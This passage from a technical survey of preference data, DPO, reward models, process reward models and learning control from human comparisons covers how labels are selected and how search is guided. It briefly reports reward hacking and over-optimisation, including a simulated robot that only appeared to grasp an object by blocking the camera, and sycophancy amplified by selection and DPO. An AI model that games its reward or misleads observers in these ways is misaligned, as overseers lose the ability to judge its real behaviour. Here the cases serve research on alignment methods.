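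Developers can also filter preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes UltraMix, a mixture of preference pairs selected from open DPO datasets by reward score and quality. Models trained on UltraMix did better across a range of benchmarks than models trained on larger individual datasets.

Correcting labels is riskier than removing examples. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a study of data for training reward models, people checked the labels on pairs of responses after a reward model had kept or reversed them. People agreed with 69 percent of the labels that one 8-billion-parameter model kept and 57 percent of those it reversed. At that rate, reversing 100 labels would correct 57 and spoil 43. People agreed more often with the labels from a combination of two reward models.

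### How DPO uses the labels

DPO trains a policy directly on pairs, with no reward model running during training. Its derivation starts from the reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty. For the policy $\pi$ that maximises this objective, the reward satisfies

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, written $\lambda$ earlier, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

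$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right].$$

Training increases $z$, which measures how far the policy has shifted towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Each pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-z)$. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so $z$ is 0 and every pair has weight one half. With $\beta = 0.5$, once the chosen answer has become twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, $z$ is 0.69 and the weight is one third.

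The reward model's score gap does not appear in this loss. As *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out, a wider gap in the ratings does not by itself give a pair more weight at the first update. Gaps of 0.01 and 5 produce the same training example, and a gap with the wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction just as strongly.

NVIDIA found a drawback in DPO, which keeps making a rejected answer less likely even when it is only slightly worse than the chosen one. In NVIDIA's runs, the probability of the chosen answers fell too, even when they were good. NVIDIA's alternative, reward-aware preference optimisation, trains $z$ to match the reward gap between the two answers. If the gap is 0.5, training stops increasing $z$ once it reaches 0.5.

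Three rounds of this method after DPO raised the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.7 to 79.9. Those rounds also involved more training and a larger dataset, so the new loss may account for only part of the gain. The method makes the size of the score gaps matter again, so a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely would set targets twice as large.

### Why developers prefer wide gaps

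With ordinary DPO, the width of the gap matters indirectly, because a wider gap makes the sign more likely to be right. The normal model from the analysis of best-of-n gives a rough idea of the effect. If scores and quality have correlation $\rho$, and two answers' scores differ by $g$ standard deviations, the probability that the higher-scoring answer is actually worse is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\rho\, g}{\sqrt{2(1 - \rho^2)}}\right),$$

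where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\rho = 0.7$, this gives:

| Score gap, in standard deviations | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are wrong | 47% | 36% | 24% | 8% | 2% |

Two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of four by about 2.

Meta found a similar pattern for *Llama 2* (2023). Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of pairs when they rated one answer significantly better. Agreement fell to 67.5 percent for "better", 60.9 percent for "slightly better" and 54.7 percent when the difference was negligible or the annotators were unsure. The annotators also agreed less with one another on close pairs, so some of these errors are theirs rather than the model's.

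Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how the choice of answer pairs affects the trained policy. They sampled 200 answers per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and selected seven: the highest, the lowest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 pairings. When the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved a length-controlled win rate of 34.63 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Using a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean instead raised the win rate to 48.18 percent.

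Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest did about 3 points worse than using a smaller score gap. When Xiao and colleagues paired answers this way, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200 brought no steady improvement and made some models worse. These pairs produced the lowest training loss, a possible sign of overfitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 answers may also have a flaw that the policy rarely repeats, so learning to avoid it changes little.

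One recommendation is to select the chosen answer from all the samples and use the lowest-scoring of five as the rejected answer, as a stand-in for one two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, the lowest of five would average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the best position for the rejected answer may be less precise than the recommendation implies.

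Two experiments with judges' ratings suggest that a moderate gap between the two responses in a pair is enough. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares three sets of 5,000 pairs. On one measure from SysBench, which tests how well models follow system instructions, the scores were 80.9 for pairs with a gap of 1, 82.9 for a gap of 2, and 83.2 for a gap of 3 or more. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, while win rates stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 percent. Cleaner labels may have made up for the lost data, or neither change may have had much effect.

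*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) appears to recommend the opposite, selecting pairs with small gaps because they are harder and have more weight in the gradient. But it calculates the gap from DPO's implicit rewards, which are ratios of policy probabilities like those in $z$, rather than from a separate reward model's scores. The two recommendations are compatible because a pair can have a wide gap in the reward model's scores, so that its label is reliable, and a small implicit gap, so that the policy can still learn from it.

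### Pairs without scores

A developer can also create a wide gap without scoring any answers, by taking the chosen answer from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weak model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes 264,806 such pairs, with chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a model half that size. In some pairs, the larger model solved a problem that the smaller one got wrong.

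*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a failed attempt to improve the judged pairs used to train an open language model. The developers replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-4.1 and updated the models that wrote the answers, but the resulting model was worse than one trained on the old dataset. They then made sure that every set of answers included some from weak models, and used the worst answer in each set as the rejected one. They also generated strong answers with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and weak answers with a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

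The method doesn't always help. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), DPO on pairs from the same two Qwen3 models changed average benchmark scores by less than 1 percent in several settings.

### Who does the scoring in published pipelines

Some developers train a reward model for this work and others use a general language model as a judge:

| Model | Source of scores or labels | Use | Reported size |
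|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Two trained reward models | Rejection sampling, later also PPO | 1.4 million human comparisons to train the reward models |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Trained reward model, plus checkers where possible | Filtering dialogues, labelling pairs | 160,000 pairs for DPO, 300,000 for the reward-aware method |
| Olmo 3 | GPT-4.1 as judge, plus strong and weak models | Labelling pairs | 125,000 strong–weak pairs |
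| Index SLM | Trained reward model for writing tasks | Labelling pairs | Over 100,000 pairs |
| LLM-jp-4 | gpt-oss-120b as judge | Filtering examples, labelling pairs | 154,561 pairs for the smaller model, 144,131 for the larger |

The figure for Olmo 3 comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), and the details of Index SLM come from *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026).

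For Llama 2, Meta used rejection sampling alone until the fourth of five training rounds, then added PPO. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for selection. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected answers, so they learned from a stronger model's output as well as from the reward model's scoring.

NVIDIA first used a language model as a judge for Nemotron, then switched to its reward model for later datasets. On benchmark pairs that are hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87 percent of the time and the judge 54 percent, little better than guessing. The comparison dates from 2024, so the reward model's advantage may not hold against current judges. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, and over 98 percent of the data for fine-tuning and preference training was synthetic.

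The LLM-jp-4 team did not use GPT, Claude or Llama models as judges because their licence terms could restrict what the team released. The LLM-jp-4 models wrote four answers to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b usually scored them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The team paired the best answer with the worst if the best scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that DPO would not simply teach the model to change the length of its answers.

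### Inherited bias and narrower data

The main objection to filtering and labelling is that they build the scorer's biases into the data. Suppose 10 percent of a policy's answers flatter the user and the reward model always scores these highest. If only the highest-scoring of four answers to each prompt is kept, $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 percent, of the answers in the resulting dataset will be flattering.

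Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove that selecting the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and that this effect grows with the number of candidates. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to have the fault, selection makes it rarer. They also took 108 models with a deliberately induced fault and fine-tuned them on data from the models' own outputs, using seven methods, one of which keeps the answer that a separate ranking model scores highest. All seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, while reward hacking generally fell. Much of the improvement in other faults came from fine-tuning on the models' own answers, even without selection, but selection contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

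*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that, in Olmo 3's training pipeline, the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through later reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by GPT led to less sycophancy than training only on strong–weak pairs. Sycophancy may therefore have causes other than a biased scorer, since DPO can pick up any trait that consistently separates chosen from rejected answers.

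Selection can also narrow the data. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2's chat model only on selected answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores of paired answers also removes prompts on which all the answers score about the same. For one mathematics dataset, the DPO data for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model included 5,000 pairs written with low reasoning effort but only 874 with high effort.

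The usual reply is that one round of selection optimises much less strongly against a reward model than long reinforcement learning does. A policy that perfectly imitated the best of four answers would have a KL divergence from the original policy of at most 0.64, far below that of the PPO policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained. The reward model also scores only answers from the original policy, so training cannot steer the policy step by step towards the reward model's errors.

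Chaudhry's experiment supports the claim about pressure, although his checker gave the model little opportunity to exploit errors. Accuracy was 67.3 percent before training and between 65.9 and 69.6 percent after one round of rejection sampling. GRPO on the same prompts raised it to between 74.3 and 78.8 percent, so rejection sampling, which applies weaker pressure, also produced less improvement.

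*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports rejection sampling with learned reward models on film reviews. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate against human-written text rose from 28.4 percent with 16 samples to 34.2 percent with 128, with no sign of over-optimisation. With a reward model further trained to be pessimistic, the win rate was between 36.6 and 39.2 percent. This suggests that the ordinary model's errors reduced quality even in a single round.

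The reply is weaker when the process is repeated. In the flattery example, if the policy imitates the selected answers perfectly and the reward model stays the same, a second round raises the share of flattering answers from 34 to 81 percent, and a third raises it to 99.9 percent. Three rounds of best-of-four apply as much selection as one round of best-of-64. Meta reduced this risk by collecting new human comparisons of the latest model's answers and updating its reward models before each round.

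## Scoring unfinished answers during generation and search

Best-of-n selection and data filtering score only complete answers. If a developer scores an answer while the language model is still writing it, they can abandon a bad start early or steer the model away from it. The scorer then has to evaluate a prefix, the part of the answer written so far.

### What a prefix score should predict

The Bradley-Terry loss compares finished answers, so it doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can minimise this loss while giving prefixes arbitrary scores. In the paper's extreme example, every prefix scores 0 and every finished answer gets its correct score. Steering a language model with those scores would change nothing until the last token. A real network's prefix scores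 won't be that uninformative, but they may mostly reflect how well the text reads so far.

A search needs to know how the answer is likely to turn out, which is what a value function predicts:

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{1:t})}\big[r(x, y_{1:t}, z)\big].$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the answer and $z$ is the rest, as the language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would write it.

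Suppose a user asks for a rhyming couplet about a sunset. A couplet that rhymes gets a reward of 2, and one that doesn't gets −1. With invented numbers, two possible first lines compare like this:

| First line | Score for the line as it reads | Chance that the model finds a rhyme | Expected final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evening sky was turning orange | 0.8 | 10% | −0.7 |
| The evening sky was turning red | 0.5 | 90% | 1.7 |

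"Orange" is the more vivid word, but hardly anything rhymes with it. A search that keeps the line ending in "orange" because it looks better loses 2.4 points of expected reward.

### Reweighting the next token

Guided decoding applies the value function at every token and leaves the language model's weights alone. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)$ be the probability of next token $z$, and $V(z)$ the value of the prefix once $z$ is added. The aim is a distribution $\pi$ with high expected value that stays close to the original:

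$$\sum_z \pi(z) V(z) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{V(z)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $V(z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

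The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice.

In the couplet, suppose the model gives "orange" a probability of 75 percent and "red" 25 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.75\,e^{-0.7} = 0.37$ and $0.25\,e^{1.7} = 1.37$, so the probability of "red" rises to 79 percent. With a stronger penalty of $\beta = 4$, it rises to only 38 percent.

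The rule is optimal for one token at a time but not necessarily for the whole answer, because $V$ assumes that the unguided model writes the rest, when in fact the guidance will continue. The best policy for whole answers weights each token by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its continuations. In the example, this policy gives "red" 68 percent, because later guidance would rescue some of the "orange" couplets. Rashid and colleagues point out that calculating this average exactly means summing over a number of continuations that grows exponentially with length.

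### Controlled decoding and its cost

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to estimate $V$. In one version, the language model generates complete answers, and the scorer learns to predict each answer's final reward from each of its prefixes. The reward of a single answer is a noisy estimate of a prefix's value, but the noise averages out over many answers. In the other version, the target for a prefix is the scorer's own average prediction over the possible next tokens, and the real reward is the target only for complete answers.

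The scorer can reweight single tokens or choose between blocks. To choose between blocks, the language model writes $K$ continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats. When the reward was the length of the answer, choosing among 6 blocks at a time matched the best of 50 whole answers. For helpfulness and harmlessness, reweighting tokens helped little, while choosing blocks helped a lot but still less than best-of-n. The scorers may have been too inaccurate. They ranked pairs of finished answers the same way people did about 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model they had learned from.

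The extra compute per token depends mainly on the size of the reward model relative to the language model. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter, so scoring $k$ candidate tokens adds about $k N_{\text{reward}} / N_{\text{language}}$ times the language model's compute, where $N$ is the number of parameters. With ten candidates and the same small reward model, Rashid and colleagues calculate an overhead of 4.3 times for GPT-2 Large but only 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B. Best-of-10 always has an overhead of 9 times. Mudgal and colleagues' scorer needs one call per token. These figures exclude the delay from scoring, which must finish before the language model can generate the next token.

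Rashid and colleagues train their own reward model on prefixes, giving each prefix the label of the answer it came from. On Reddit summaries, guidance from this model gave an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for a reward model trained only on finished answers and 2.2 for best-of-10. On dialogue, best-of-10 scored far higher (0.17) than guidance from the prefix-trained model (−0.88) or the model trained on finished answers (−0.97). The prefix labels also reflect how answers in the preference dataset continued, and the current language model may continue the same prefixes differently.

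A later paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), scores a prefix by its best possible continuation. Both first lines of the couplet would then score 2, as long as some rhyme for "orange" exists. Scoring this way makes sense only if the search is good enough to find that rhyme.

### Labels for single steps

Solutions to mathematics problems are naturally scored step by step. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a language model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly chose to label wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, because the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly.

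Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and they scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities. The solutions it scored highest were correct on 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions to each, its choices were correct 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for majority voting. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, using the large process reward model instead of people to label the solutions, and training on step labels again gave better results.

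*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced expensive human labels with labels computed from sampled continuations. A language model finished the solution eight times from each step. The step's "soft" label is the share of these attempts that reached the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them did. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on the hard labels. When it chose among 256 solutions to each competition problem, accuracy was 47.0 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for a model trained on final answers. Using it for rewards in PPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, while rewarding only the final answer raised it to 31.3 percent.

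Those accuracies are from 2023. By January 2025, another 7-billion-parameter model solved 87.1 percent of the same kind of problem by majority vote over eight solutions.

### A correct step and a promising one

Lightman and colleagues' labellers judged whether a step was correct, while Wang and colleagues' continuations measure how often a particular model succeeds from it. Take the question of what the last digit of $7^{100}$ is. The answer is 1. The success rates below are invented, for a small language model with no calculator:

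| First step | Correct? | Chance of reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1. | Yes | 95% |
| Multiply out $7^{100}$ in full and read off the last digit. | Yes | 10% |
| Every even power of 7 above $7^2$ ends in 1. | No | 90% |

The third step is false, because $7^6$ is 117,649, but it happens to give the right digit for $7^{100}$. Someone checking a proof should reject that step, while someone who only wants the answer should worry more about the second step, which is valid but requires 85-digit arithmetic.

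With eight continuations, the third step would almost certainly get a hard label of 1. The second step would get a label of 0 with probability $0.9^8$, or 43 percent.

The literature often conflates whether a step is correct with whether it leads to a correct final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines a step's reward as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines it as the probability that the step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. *AutoPRM* (2024) combines both criteria, since its annotators marked a step as an error if its reasoning was wrong or if it made the right answer unreachable. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) takes as an axiom that any solution containing an incorrect step ends in a wrong answer, which makes the two agree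 by definition. The third row of the table is a counterexample to that axiom, as are many real solutions.

Tracking changes in the chance of success helps a little. *AutoPSV* (2024) describes a verifier that learns from final answers, then labels each step by how much the predicted chance of success changes. A fall from 90 to 30 percent suggests an error, whereas a steady 30 percent suggests a hard problem. But a valid step that makes success less likely, such as multiplying out $7^{100}$, would still look like an error.

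### What the Qwen team found

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team first followed the *Math-Shepherd* recipe and got disappointing results. The team then trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested each model in two ways. Best-of-8 measures how often the solution the model picks from eight candidates has the right final answer. ProcessBench tests whether the model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there is none, and its F1 score balances accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

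| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders, and none of the three models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to language models often reaching the right answer through faulty steps, especially on harder problems. Best-of-8 counts such a solution as a success, so catching the fault doesn't raise a reward model's score and may lower it. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but faulty steps, the published *Math-Shepherd* model found the error 14 percent of the time, and the model trained on human labels found it 38 percent of the time.

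Four published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40 percent of solutions, so they seem to have been scoring mainly the answer.

They fixed this by keeping only the examples for which the continuations and a judge gave the same location for the first error, about 40 percent of the data. The final 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. But judging steps was hardly better than judging whole solutions for choosing among finished solutions. The 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 69.3 on best-of-8, and a reward model of the same size that scores only whole solutions scored 68.9. With 64 solutions to choose from, on a somewhat different set of tests, the whole-solution model scored higher, 60.5 to 59.2.

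How to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. If they are probabilities that each step is correct, their product is the probability that every step is correct. If they are probabilities of eventual success, a solution might score 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 as it nears the answer. The product is then 0.27, even though the last score means success is certain. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last score for models trained on continuations, and report that this worked better. In their detailed results, however, the product did slightly better than the last score for three published models of this type.

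### Searching step by step

The simplest step-level search is greedy. The language model proposes several next steps, the reward model picks one, and the process repeats. Zhang and colleagues tried this with eight proposals per step, and their largest process reward model reached 66.6 percent, compared with 66.5 percent when the whole-solution reward model chose among eight complete solutions. They suggest that a step can be correct without leading to the answer, and that a value function may suit search better. Greedy search also can't go back after a bad choice.

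Beam search keeps several partial solutions at each step. With a width of 4 and an expansion of 8, the language model extends each of four prefixes in eight ways, and the search keeps the four of the 32 results that the reward model scores highest. The scores must therefore be comparable between different lines of reasoning, whereas greedy search compares only continuations of the same prefix. In one set-up in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), raising the expansion from 4 to 8 improved accuracy on competition problems from 68.8 to 70.5 percent, but accuracy was 70.0 percent with an expansion of 12.

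A search can also accept the first step that a verifier approves. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes between the verifier accepting a wrong step, which can make the answer wrong, and rejecting the correct ones, which can leave the search with no answer.

Repeated selection also amplifies the effect of the reward model's errors. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence of block-by-block selection by the best-of-n formula times the number of blocks. For one choice among eight answers, the formula gives 1.2. For ten successive choices among eight steps, the bound is 12, which best-of-n would reach only with about 460,000 answers. The true divergence may be much lower, but over-optimisation can set in with far fewer candidates per choice than in best-of-n. This fits Mudgal and colleagues' finding that larger blocks gave a better trade-off between quality and divergence.

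### Verifiers that write, and agents that use tools

Many newer step verifiers write out their reasoning before scoring. *PRISM* (2026) instructs an ordinary language model to mark each step +1, 0 or −1, and to give −1 to any step that depends on a wrong one. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that reasons about a solution, labels every step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. In training, the reward depends only on that prediction. If the step labels improve, it is because checking the steps helps the verifier judge the answer.

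Proofs have no final answer to compare, so continuations can't supply labels for their steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead bases its step labels on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of any of these verifiers, because most steps are correct. In a sample of 1,152 human-labelled steps used in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), 11.2 percent contained errors, so a verifier that approved every step would be right 88.8 percent of the time.

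*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when agents search the web, run code or click through a program, the correctness of a single action is often unclear, and developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. For example, whether opening a file was the right step depends on whether the file held anything useful. AgentPRM, a reward model that *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses for comparison, models both an action's promise and its progress towards the goal. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses one score for whether the agent executed an action properly and another for what the action contributed. An agent that presses the button it intended to, but on a page irrelevant to the task, scores well on execution and badly on contribution.

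Older step rewards for such agents gave credit only for matching an expert's recorded action, so an agent learned nothing once it strayed from the expert's path. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), a reward model takes the instruction, the earlier actions and the proposed action, and answers yes or no. The developers use it for training with GRPO, not for choosing actions live. They argue that training averages over many judgements, while in live use one wrong judgement can decide what the agent does. But averaging removes only errors that vary from case to case. If the reward model consistently approves steps that merely look plausible, a danger that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of, training will make the policy produce more of them.

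## Learning control from human comparisons of behaviour

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to specify. Most people can tell which of two simulated robots did a better backflip, which of two walking gaits is more comfortable, or which of two cars merged more courteously. But hardly anyone could write a formula for these qualities in terms of joint angles and speeds.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares two ways of teaching a backflip to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot: a hand-written reward function and human comparisons of behaviour. The researchers spent two hours writing the reward function, which, among other things, multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height. The robot trained with it learned to flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 choices between pairs of short clips, which took a person less than an hour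 to make.

People can also demonstrate some tasks, but not all of them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) that it is difficult to demonstrate the motion of a robot arm with many joints, or an aggressive driving manoeuvre. To make a comparison, a person only needs to recognise which behaviour is better.

### From a choice between clips to a reward for each step

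A robot policy usually learns from a reward at every time step, while a person who watches a clip gives one verdict on all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connect the two by adding up the rewards in each clip. For clips $A$ and $B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(o_t, a_t),$$

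where $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ is the learned reward for taking action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a clip's total reward as its score. If the steps of clip $A$ get rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and those of clip $B$ get 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2, the totals are 1.5 and 0.5 and the probability is 0.73.

One comparison can't show which step made the preferred clip better. But similar steps appear in many clips, surrounded by different steps, and the network tends to give them similar rewards. If people keep preferring clips that show Hopper upside down in mid-air, the network learns to reward that position.

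Adding a constant to every step's reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the comparisons don't determine this constant. The constant matters when the policy can affect how long an attempt lasts. If an attempt ends when the robot falls, adding 0.1 to every step gives a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps an extra 100 points, while subtracting enough from every step can make it best to fall immediately. Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, but they did so because an early ending would reveal part of the task to the policy.

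They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. Without this adjustment, mistakenly choosing the option whose total is lower by 10 produces a loss of about 10. With it, the loss from any single answer is at most about 3.0, so a mistake has less influence on the reward model.

### Training on a few hundred comparisons

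In Christiano and colleagues' method, three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in a simulator and learns by reinforcement learning from the rewards that a reward model predicts. The software cuts pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says the two can't be compared. The reward model trains on the answers as they arrive, and the policy always uses the latest version of the reward model.

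The clips lasted one to two seconds. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and with very short ones people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Christiano and colleagues therefore used the shortest clips for which the time to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. People typically took 3 to 5 seconds to answer.

The reward model has to learn from labels on a small fraction of the policy's behaviour. For the backflip, a person compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, or 45 minutes of footage, while the policy trained for about 70 simulated hours. The person therefore judged about 1 percent of the behaviour, and the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest.

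To choose the clips, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They normalised the three models' outputs and used the average as the reward.

The method was first tested on tasks with a known reward that was hidden from the policy. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as error-free answers computed from the true reward. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than computed ones, apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot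 that was standing upright. Each result with human answers comes from a single run.

The raters' instructions were quite precise. For Hopper, they had to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and use height to break near-ties, which is almost a reward function in words. The backflip is a better test of learning a goal that is hard to specify, but for that task the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by eye.

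Training with 5,500 human comparisons gave mixed results on seven Atari games. Policies trained on comparisons computed from the true reward matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never did on Breakout or SpaceInvaders. Human comparisons were often about as useful as 40 percent fewer computed ones. With human comparisons, the policy failed to finish the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of reinforcement learning with the true reward, which relied on random exploration and rarely got past another car. The human comparisons helped because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

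People have to keep labelling as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. It had over-optimised a reward model that was not trained on the policy's current behaviour.

People can also label behaviour wrongly because their view of it is misleading. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

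Christiano and colleagues say their approach is essentially the one Akrour and co-workers used in 2012 and 2014. Those earlier studies covered tasks with at most four degrees of freedom, used rewards that were linear in hand-written features, and had people compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Wilson and co-workers had also used short clips in 2012, but they simulated the answers with the same statistical model that they then fitted.

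### Choosing which question to ask

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information. If a reward depends on five weights, each with 16 equally likely values, identifying them takes at least 20 answers, even if every question halves the remaining possibilities. Comparing two randomly chosen clips rarely does that, so choosing questions well can save the person a lot of time.

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions for learning how a person wants a car to drive. Their algorithm doesn't pick from recorded behaviour but computes two new trajectories that the car could physically follow. The reward is typically a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = \omega^\top \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists measurements of trajectory $\xi$, such as its speed and its distance from other cars, and $\omega$ holds the unknown weights. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over $\omega$.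 Each answer reduces the probability of weights that made it unlikely, and the algorithm looks for the question that should remove the most probability, or "volume". If $\bar p(q)$ is the overall probability of answer $q$, averaged over the possible weights, the expected volume removed is

$$1 - \sum_q \bar p(q)^2.$$

In simulated driving, this method approached the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions and methods that didn't generate new ones. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, but Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) reports that volume removal works well in practice.

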